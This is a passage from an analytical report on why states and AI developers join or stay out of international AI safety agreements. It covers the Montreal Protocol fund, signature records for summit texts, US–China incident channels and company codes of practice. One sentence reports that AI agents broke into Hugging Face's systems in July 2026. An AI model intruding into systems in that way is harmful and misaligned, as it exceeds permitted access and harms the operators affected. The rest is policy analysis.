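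Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Treaties that promised assistance attracted substantially more countries. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not appear to keep countries away.

The size of assistance's effect is uncertain because negotiators do not add it at random. The comparison will understate the effect if they offer assistance mainly when they expect poor countries to hold back, and overstate it if they offer assistance mainly for popular causes.

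### How the Montreal Protocol brought in India and China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply.

India and China still refused to join. They used few CFCs per person, but both expected their people to buy many more refrigerators. They objected to paying for costlier substitutes when rich countries had caused most of the damage. The two had more than a third of the world's population, so growth in their CFC use could have cancelled much of the cuts made by other countries.

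In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund. It began with $160 million for three years, and the parties would add as much as $80 million if India and China joined the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The fund paid developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory needed new equipment to work without CFCs, for example, the fund could pay for that equipment but not for expanding the factory. It also paid for training, technical advice and government offices to collect data and manage the change. Developing and industrialised countries each had seven seats on the committee that approved projects, so the recipients helped decide how the money was spent.

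By 2009 every member state of the UN had ratified the protocol. India and China had asked for money, got it and then joined, which suggests that the money mattered. But the protocol also restricted trade. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members either. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions did much to make the protocol work. A country that stayed out would have lost both the fund's money and its foreign suppliers, so we cannot tell from this case what the money or the trade restrictions would have achieved alone.

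The money gave states a reason to join because only parties to the protocol could receive it, and it covered the particular costs that the protocol imposed. It therefore lowered the burden of membership without making staying out more attractive.

India and China could also bargain because rich countries needed them. Few poorer states have that kind of power over AI today. If a country has no frontier developer and few advanced chips, its absence from a testing regime does little harm, and members have little reason to pay it to join. Countries that host large data centres or might buy chips on behalf of others are in a stronger position.

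### What AI regimes offer poorer states

The World Internet Conference's November 2025 report found that existing arrangements for cooperation on innovation had no dedicated, long-term channel of support for AI. Most help came as short projects that gave the recipient institutions no lasting support. Offers have increased since then, but none resembles the Multilateral Fund.

The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every state. At the first session, Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, but the dialogue has no fund of its own. *Governing AI for Humanity* had recommended a global fund for AI and a network to develop capacity. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after that.

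China plans a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The day after the signing ceremony, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). If China divided them equally among the 118 states in the UN count, each would get about 42.

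States have signed the agreement much faster than they have carried it out. The number of signatories grew from 29 in July to 38 by November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first of them to approve it, when preparations for full operation were still under way. Russia's government accepted it in a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

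Opinions of the organisation differ. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion held a week after the signing. Speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and called the organisation more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Whether African membership was low depends on the comparison, because the ten African states that signed made up a third of the first signatories but less than a fifth of the continent's countries. Togo and Sudan have since raised the number to at least twelve.

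Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, and nothing in the announcement suggests that only members will get them. One view in the same discussion was that China has helped other countries more by releasing AI models that anyone can download. Poor countries can benefit from these models without joining anything. The growth in membership is therefore weak evidence that training brought states in. Some may have joined to please China, to gain a say in a new body, or because membership has required little of them so far.

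American offers are tied more closely to membership, though their purpose is trade, not safety. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after ten joined at a summit in June 2026, including Argentina, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama. The State Department then invited applications for grants of $1 million to $50 million, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports that could later expand to other members. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Access may attract governments more strongly than training, because a country that loses access cannot easily replace it. A safety regime could also use access to attract members, for example by giving their institutes time on powerful computers or early access to models for testing.

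The Global Partnership on AI tried outreach without large sums of money. Its ministers committed to a more diverse membership, focusing on low- and middle-income countries, and Morocco decided to join after their 2024 meeting in Belgrade. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) treats this as a sign that the outreach was starting to work, but one new member can't show that, since Morocco may have had other reasons for joining.

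Gruver-Barr and LaForge suggested a different model in 2023. They thought direct payments from rich governments to poor ones were politically impossible, and pointed to Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations that has helped immunise nearly 900 million children. An equivalent for AI could pool money for data and infrastructure. It would build capacity, but it would increase participation in a safety regime only if the partners linked some of the help to the regime's work.

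### Whether wide membership weakens the terms

Some researchers doubt that a regime should try to include every state from the start. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states can cooperate more deeply if the keenest ones set the rules first and admit others later. If reluctant states help write the first text, they will weaken it, and the members may find it hard to strengthen afterwards.

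The summit declarations give this argument some support. The Bletchley Declaration, backed by 28 countries, warned of possible catastrophic harm. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 had about twice as many signatories and focused more on inclusion and sustainability. Britain refused to sign it, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. But the hosts and the political climate had also changed, so the larger number of countries may not have caused the change in content.

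Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off arises mainly when every member must accept the same obligation. Suppose three states would accept 10, 8 and 2 safety inspections a year. A treaty that sets the same number for all three can require only 2 each, or 6 in total. Without the third state, the first two could agree on 8 each, or 16 in total. If each state may accept a different number, all three can join and the total is 20.

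The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries the same targets as other countries but ten more years to meet them. Bernauer and colleagues' results suggest that negotiators can bring more states into a treaty by offering assistance instead of removing monitoring. An AI regime could require full testing from states with frontier developers and ask the rest to report incidents and large data centres.

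Supporters of wide membership add that excluding states creates its own problems. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by contributors from eight countries in the Global South, argues that including those countries makes international agreements more legitimate and adapts safeguards to local conditions. A government that did not help write a rule may later see little reason to obey it. The South Indian irrigation survey supports this for farmers, but no AI regime has existed long enough to show whether the same is true of states.

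The consequences of leaving poorer states out will also depend on where AI is developed. A developer avoiding a limit on training could build its data centre in a country that never joined. Members would then need that country's consent to inspect the site, and its government could ask for much more in return than it would have accepted at the start.

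## Do the most powerful states stay out?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have signed some international texts on AI safety and stayed out of others. Other states have refused too. Britain turned down a summit statement in 2025, and most of the states at a 2026 conference on military AI did not sign its final text.

### Who signed what

The table shows how five states responded to eight texts.

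| Text | United States | China | Britain | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, from September 2024 | Signed | Could not sign at first | Signed | Through the EU | Could not sign at first |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
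| A Coruña text on military AI, February 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, at its launch in September 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | No | No | Yes, by the second day | Yes | Not on the first list |

The Bletchley row follows the list of countries represented at the end of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). LUMSA (2023), an Italian university, reproduces the declaration in full.

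Later counts vary with the date and what people counted. For the Paris statement, *Paris Summit* (The Brussels Times, 2025) gave 58 countries on the day, and Climate Action later gave 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Some reports said 22 states launched the Call for Control. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, because the signatories included both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

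The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. At first, only the Council's members, the EU and states that had helped negotiate the treaty could sign it. China and India were in none of these groups, so their absence is not evidence of what they think of it. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden, but the treaty binds a state only after that state ratifies it.

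The United States joined four of the eight texts, and China three of the seven that were open to it. Britain joined six of the eight and France seven. Part of this difference comes from hosting, since a host rarely refuses its own text. France hosted both Paris meetings, and Britain hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul. Excluding the texts from their own meetings, Britain joined four of six and France five of six. The United States and China still joined less often, but with so few texts, one decision either way changes the comparison considerably.

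The European Union, a great power by Drezner's measure of market size, has rarely stayed out. It joined the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit texts and signed the convention, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Call for Control. However, the EU has few frontier developers, so it would lose little from limits on them. France and Germany were less willing when a binding rule affected their own companies. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that they successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, because they feared becoming less competitive. France's record of signing declarations may therefore be a poor guide to how it would respond to a treaty with burdensome obligations.

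### The reasons governments gave

The United States did not immediately explain why it refused to sign the Paris statement, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters. Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That is an argument against strict rules, but the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contained none and was mostly a list of shared priorities. The Trump administration was then removing language about diversity and sustainability from American policy, so the title alone may have been unwelcome, but this is an inference.

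American officials have objected more openly to the United Nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel exists to summarise research and has no power over any state or company, so the objection seems to have been to the UN's role more than to any burden on the United States.

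In September 2026, two days before the launch of the Call for Control, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

Defending Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that the country would only sign initiatives that served its national interest. The government also said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance. Some of its criticism was the opposite of Vance's, since Britain wanted more in the text about security, while Vance warned against too much regulation. Two states can refuse the same text for incompatible reasons, in which case no single change of wording would satisfy both.

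Judging China's motives takes more inference, because reports on the A Coruña conference and the Call for Control note its absence but give no Chinese explanation. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This could explain its absence from the Call for Control, which asks UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification", but not its absence from the Seoul statement, which involved no inspections.

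### Whether the leading powers can simply act alone

Chatham House's explanation depends directly on power. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies, so it can regulate them at home if it wants to and has no incentive to restrain them through an international agreement. In the terms used earlier, it has a good outside option. Italy and Kenya cannot get the same result from domestic law, because the companies that build frontier models are mostly based elsewhere.

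With its own laws, the United States can make American models safer but cannot make a Chinese developer test its models. If it fears accidents or misuse abroad, it still needs other governments to act. A good outside option can therefore explain why the United States rejects a limit on its own companies, but not why it would refuse an agreement that puts the same limit on its rivals.

This explanation also does not fit the American record over time. The United States was the leading AI power in 2023 and 2024, when it backed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul statement and two texts on the military use of AI, and it still was in February 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris statement. Its lead alone therefore cannot explain the change. That lead may still be a necessary part of the explanation, because a state with more to lose from isolation might have kept signing after its government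 changed its mind.

The third REAIM conference on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, produced a text with 20 non-binding principles, such as human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed it, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. The United States and China did not sign, but Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine did.

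That leaves 48 other states that attended and did not sign, most of them far from the AI frontier. About 60 states had endorsed the text from the previous conference, held in Seoul in 2024. China was not one of them, so the United States accounts for only one of the roughly 25 signatures lost since then. Some states that endorsed the 2024 text may not have come to Spain, but two powerful states declining to sign cannot alone explain a fall of that size.

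American power may still have affected other countries indirectly. Several people at the conference told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and doubt about where it would lead, made some countries hesitant to sign. A government that relies on American protection might prefer to wait to see what the United States will accept. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that other delegations were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those in the earlier text.

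### Whether they fear each other

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice at A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries went ahead. The invented figures below show what one state gets, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
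| The state restrains itself | 6 | 1 |
| The state does not | 8 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the state gets 2 more by not restraining itself. The rival faces the same figures, so each ends up with 3, although both could have had 6. Promising restraint doesn't change this, because each state still gains by breaking its promise. Now suppose a state loses 5 if it breaks its promise while the other keeps its own. Cheating would then bring 3 instead of 8, and each state would prefer to keep its promise as long as it expected the other to do so. But the penalty can only be applied if someone detects the cheating. If Chatham House is right that China will not accept intrusive inspections, the two countries lack the means of detection they would need to escape the dilemma.

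If fear of the rival decided the matter, the United States and China would usually sign together or refuse together. They have in fact produced every combination:

- Both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.
- The United States signed the Seoul ministerial statement and the 2024 text on military AI without China.
- China signed the Paris summit statement without the United States.
- Neither signed the A Coruña text, the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

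The 2024 text on military AI is the hardest of these to reconcile with the argument. Fear of a rival should matter most in military affairs, yet the United States endorsed that text while China stayed out. The United States did not do the same in 2026, and its fear of China may have grown in between, since Chinese developers had released much stronger models. But every text in the list is non-binding, so a government that worries about falling behind loses little by signing. The dilemma therefore explains why no treaty limits training better than it explains why a state refuses to sign a declaration.

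### What a change of government explains

The United States changed its position within weeks of a change of president. The Biden administration had endorsed every major text of 2023 and 2024 that the country was invited to join. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and his administration refused to sign the Paris summit statement on 11 February. The country's companies, chips and military strength had hardly changed in those three weeks, so the new government was almost the only difference.

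The comparison is imperfect, because the Paris statement dealt less with safety than the Bletchley Declaration, and a different American president might also have disliked it. It is less likely that this difference in content fully explains the refusal, because the Trump administration also refused to join the later Call for Control and Paris Call, which returned to testing, incidents and loss of human control.

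The same administration did endorse the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, and much of it concerned spreading the benefits of AI. At the summit Kratsios repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI, so the administration evidently did not see signing as a concession. The United States also had a diplomatic reason to please the host, because India joined Pax Silica during the summit.

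A change of government explains British decisions much less well. Starmer's government refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 but signed both the New Delhi declaration and the A Coruña text a year later. Andy Burnham, who succeeded him in the summer of 2026, did not sign the Call for Control in September but signed the Paris Call in November. Each prime minister signed at least one text and left another unsigned, so the explanation must lie in the texts or the circumstances.

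Britain signed at A Coruña and joined the Paris Call when the United States would not, so it does not simply copy American decisions either. But its ties to Washington probably affect its choices. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said the government would want to stay aligned with the United States partly because Britain has special access to American models through its AI Security Institute. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he still wanted Britain to sign the Call for Control, then offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it.

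If Jones is right, Britain refused to sign in September because it depends on American companies. It has more expertise in testing than nearly any other state, but needs those companies to supply the models it tests. Signing something that annoyed Washington could put that access at risk. The Paris Call would have been safer in this respect, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it too.

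Burnham gave a different reason. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker", on good terms with the United States, Europe and China, and he said he would assure Trump that he was seeking a balance between too much regulation and no safeguards. The two accounts are compatible, since a government that depends on one side has a motive to present itself as neutral. Britain also kept working with those who had written the text it did not sign. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in November, covers cooperation on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

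### Whether the wording and the forum matter

China has had the same leader throughout and has become steadily stronger in AI, so neither a change of government nor a loss of power can explain why it signed in Paris and not in Seoul. The texts it joined in 2025 and 2026 emphasise development and access, as does the organisation it founded in Shanghai. It also backed the UN's scientific panel. China seems to prefer bodies that include developing countries and in which Western states do not set the terms. The Bletchley Declaration, a British text about safety that China also signed, is an exception.

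A missing signature may mean little, as France's case shows. President Macron did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, but seven weeks later he produced the Paris Call, which praises the earlier text by name as part of the groundwork for cooperation. Both texts call for independent evaluation of frontier models and for reporting of incidents, but they differ on who would be in charge. The Call for Control raises the possibility of a new international institution, while the Paris Call puts developers under the oversight of national authorities and builds on existing frameworks. France may have preferred this arrangement, or it may have wanted to lead its own initiative.

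The people behind the Call for Control expected the choice of forum to matter. Finnish President Alexander Stubb said he would personally prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. Stubb also thought guardrails would be in the interest of both China and the United States. If he is right, both have a reason to join, and the task is to find a form they will accept.

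Objections to wording are hard to test, because a government that dislikes a whole regime can always find a sentence to complain about. Better evidence that wording matters would be a draft that changed after a state objected and that the state then signed. The convention comes closest to this. During the negotiations, the United States and several other countries pressed for freedom to decide how far its obligations would apply to private companies. The final text leaves each party some choice in this, and the United States signed. However, it could sign without accepting much constraint, because private companies own its most advanced AI.

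### The arrangements that the leading powers chose

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have joined arrangements they made themselves. On 20 September 2026, the day before the Call for Control launched, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating AI concerns. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that week, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

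An incident channel avoids most of the difficulties that keep the two states out of larger regimes. Neither has to trust the other to hold back, because a warning about a runaway system is useful even to a country that is racing ahead. They don't have to admit inspectors or give any third country a say over the terms. However, the channel does less than a larger regime, since it may help contain an accident but does not require anyone to test a model beforehand.

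Chatham House had predicted that substantive cooperation might emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing was clearly worse than coordinating. The order of events in 2026 partly supports this. In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September the two governments announced the channel. But the summit was due anyway, and a channel for incidents is much less than the durable system of rules that Chatham House had in mind.

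Other states benefit from an arrangement between two countries if it prevents an accident from becoming a confrontation. But they cannot join it, and they learn of an incident only if one of the two decides to tell them. The agreement also shows that powerful states do not always avoid safety cooperation. The United States and China were willing to deal with each other when the terms suited both, even as they ignored a text that 20 other states had put forward in the same week.

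The agreement that the United States reached with eight partners in November 2026 is a supply pact rather than an AI safety regime, which would deal with what a model might do, whoever built it. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes an effort to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The purpose is to protect members against a rival, although "safeguard" in the headline could suggest AI safety. A supply pact deals with who can get the chips, materials and know-how, so it could succeed completely without making any model safer.

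It resembles Pax Silica, which began with seven countries in December 2025. The Australian Government's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) describes the agreement as a partnership for secure supply chains and lists Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as signatories. Chatham House calls it a "coalition of capabilities", in which members exchange economic benefits instead of relying on common values. Only members share these benefits, which makes them a club good, and the United States has enough go-it-alone power to start such a club without asking the rest of the world. For AI companies at home, the Trump administration has also preferred a voluntary accord to an international text.

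Supply pacts might discourage US partners from signing AI safety texts that Washington dislikes, or they might leave those partners freer to sign by reassuring them that their access to chips is secure. The available cases fit the second possibility better. Australia, Singapore and Kazakhstan all joined Pax Silica, and their leaders all signed the Call for Control. Membership therefore does not prevent a state from supporting mandatory testing, although three countries are too few to show whether it makes others more hesitant.

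The pacts could also make an agreement with China harder. Each one shows the Chinese government that the United States and its partners are organising against it in AI, and a government that feels threatened will be less willing to open its laboratories. But the November pact came after the two countries agreed on their incident channel, which suggests that they can compete over supply and still talk about accidents.

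### A possible test in 2027

Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common AI standards. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed Manchester Compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. According to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, Prime Minister Burnham told the UN that he wanted a single global set of principles and standards, and in the same speech announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to defend British infrastructure.

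The plan needs the approval of the United States and China, as Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* notes in its account of a Politico investigation. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions spoke of something close to a "coalition of the willing", in which whichever states agree would go ahead. Britain will put international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This gives reluctant states some influence over British law too, and a long negotiation could leave Britain with neither an agreement nor dedicated legislation.

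The compact could help separate the rival explanations, because its main elements are close to those of the Call for Control but its forum and sponsor are different. If the Trump administration accepts independent checks in Manchester after ignoring them in New York, the forum was probably the obstacle. If it refuses again, the obstacle is more likely to be the content, or any international commitment. China's answer would be informative in a different way, because China is a full G20 member and could shape the text from the start, which it could not do with the Finnish and Norwegian text.

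## Which AI developers join?

Rich developers differ in which agreements they join as much as powerful states do. Microsoft stayed out of a White House accord in September 2026 but signed the Paris Call six weeks later, while Meta and Google joined the accord but did not sign the Call. The table shows which of four texts ten developers had signed by 10 November 2026, except for the EU column, which dates from September.

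| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Cohere (Canada) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
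| Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | – | No |

The dashes are there because only American companies signed the accord, so the absence of the other three is weak evidence of their views.

Spending does not predict these choices. In order of planned investment for 2026, Amazon joined two of the four texts, Google three, Microsoft three and Meta two. OpenAI and Anthropic, younger companies that rely heavily on other firms' data centres, joined all four.

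### What joining involves

The Seoul commitments are the broadest of these regimes. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists American companies, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the Gulf among them. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments as a pledge by "leading AI organisations", but set no formal test for which organisations counted as leading. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

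Each signatory promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to state the threshold at which a risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it has a large say in how much its promise will restrict it.

The Frontier Model Forum is more exclusive. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. A member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and contribute to the Forum's joint work. These requirements shut out most small developers, however careful they are. In 2025 the members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This information is a club good, but a small company that builds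 on similar technology might need the same warnings.

The EU code of practice is open to any provider of general-purpose models and requires the most of those who join. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. Signatories document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and, if their models are among the most advanced, identify and manage the risk of large-scale harm. In return, they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They also sit on a task force, chaired by the EU's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that joined the task force.

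The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. That was fewer than the 26 companies Kroet (2025) reported when the code opened for signature, but the large American signatories all remained. The organisations that left the list were small and little known, and some may not have been providers of general-purpose models.

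Under the one-page White House accord, a company sets up internal controls on its frontier models and an internal team to check that they work. It also appoints an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members to oversee all of this. The accord has no penalties or timeline. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

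Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies that signed the Paris Call: the five in the table plus Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Developers of advanced models promise to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and set up ways to shut the models down. Stanciuc notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that executives of seven companies took part in the meeting, so at least three of the signatories did not send an executive.

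The Call remains open to new signatories, so if Google, Meta and Amazon stay out for long, a missing invitation cannot explain it. But the list was one day old on 10 November, and a large company may need weeks for its lawyers to approve a text.

### Why Meta refused one European code and signed another

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that he also thought the code would slow down AI in Europe and hurt European companies. Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026.

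In the same summer of 2026, though, Meta announced that it would sign another voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). The two decisions are useful to compare because the company, its wealth and the authority asking were the same in both.

Several explanations for Meta's earlier refusal fit badly with its later signature. The AI Act stands behind both codes, so an objection to European rules, or to anything backed by law, cannot alone explain why Meta signed only the second. The second code also sets substantial requirements. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, providers have to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

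One difference between the codes is how much each would have changed what Meta already did. Reinisch points out that Meta had been labelling AI-generated content since February 2024 and was working with other companies on common techniques. A company that has already built most of what a code requires needs to do little more to join, and it gains if its competitors have to follow. The code for general-purpose models would have changed more of how Meta trained and documented its models. Part of it concerned pirated training material, a sensitive subject for Meta because authors had sued it for training on pirated books.

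Copyright cannot be the whole explanation, however. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show by other means that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright. Meta could have done the same. Its refusal to sign the safety chapter suggests that it either objects to the code more broadly or wants to keep its freedom on safety too.

Meta's two decisions also differed in timing. It refused the first code a year before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models, and signed the second a few days before the labelling duties took effect. A distant penalty may have mattered less to Meta. But the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026, and Meta had not joined the first code a month later, so a closer penalty was not enough to change its mind.

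Meta helped shape the terms of the White House accord. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) collects press accounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. According to these accounts, a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner led him to propose the accord, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support. The accounts rely mainly on unnamed people familiar with the events, and Meta declined to comment to one of the outlets.

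A company can be expected to sign its own draft, but Meta also signed the Seoul commitments and the labelling code, which others wrote. The texts it accepted all seem to place only a modest burden on it. A company that writes a text can leave out terms that would hurt it, but it can also accept someone else's text that asks for little that is new. On this reading, authorship matters mostly because it shapes the terms. The evidence is five decisions by one company, and any of them could have had a reason that never became public.

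### Microsoft's choices are harder to explain

Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call but not the accord. A wish to avoid demanding terms would not explain this, because the accord had no legal force and the EU code is the strictest of the four. The accord is also similar in substance to the Paris Call, since both involve stronger internal oversight and checks by outsiders.

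One possible reason Microsoft did not sign the accord is that it did not want to endorse a draft by Meta, a competitor, especially one that made Zuckerberg look like the industry's spokesman. But Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also compete with Meta, and they signed.

The accord also came together quickly. Zuckerberg discussed the idea at a dinner the week before, and the executives agreed the text over lunch on 29 September. Promising an independent board committee affects how a company governs itself, so a chief executive might want to ask the board first. Bezos attended for Amazon, although he is not its chief executive. If haste was the obstacle, both companies should be willing to sign later.

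Microsoft's attitude to regulators may have played a part. In July 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign the EU code and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement, as quoted in Hello Partner's *Meta refuses to sign EU AI Code of Practice in shocking statement*. Smith also joined the Paris discussions. The company may prefer texts that public authorities sponsor and that its government customers abroad recognise. This would explain the European signatures better than the American absence, because the White House is also a public authority.

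No direct evidence supports any of these explanations. Microsoft's wealth did not change in the six weeks between its refusal in September and its signature in November, so wealth alone cannot explain both decisions.

### Do demanding terms keep large companies out?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives two reasons why developers might prefer loose commitments. They are tempted to free ride on each other's precautions, and a company that specifies exactly what it will do when a model crosses some threshold loses room to negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors. Mengesha expects companies to resist real constraints unless they regard the rules as fair, technically justified and equally strict for their rivals.

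Some companies have written that last condition into their policies. Mengesha points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous capability threshold without those safeguards. This exception protects a company from falling behind, but one careless competitor can then lead the others to weaken their precautions.

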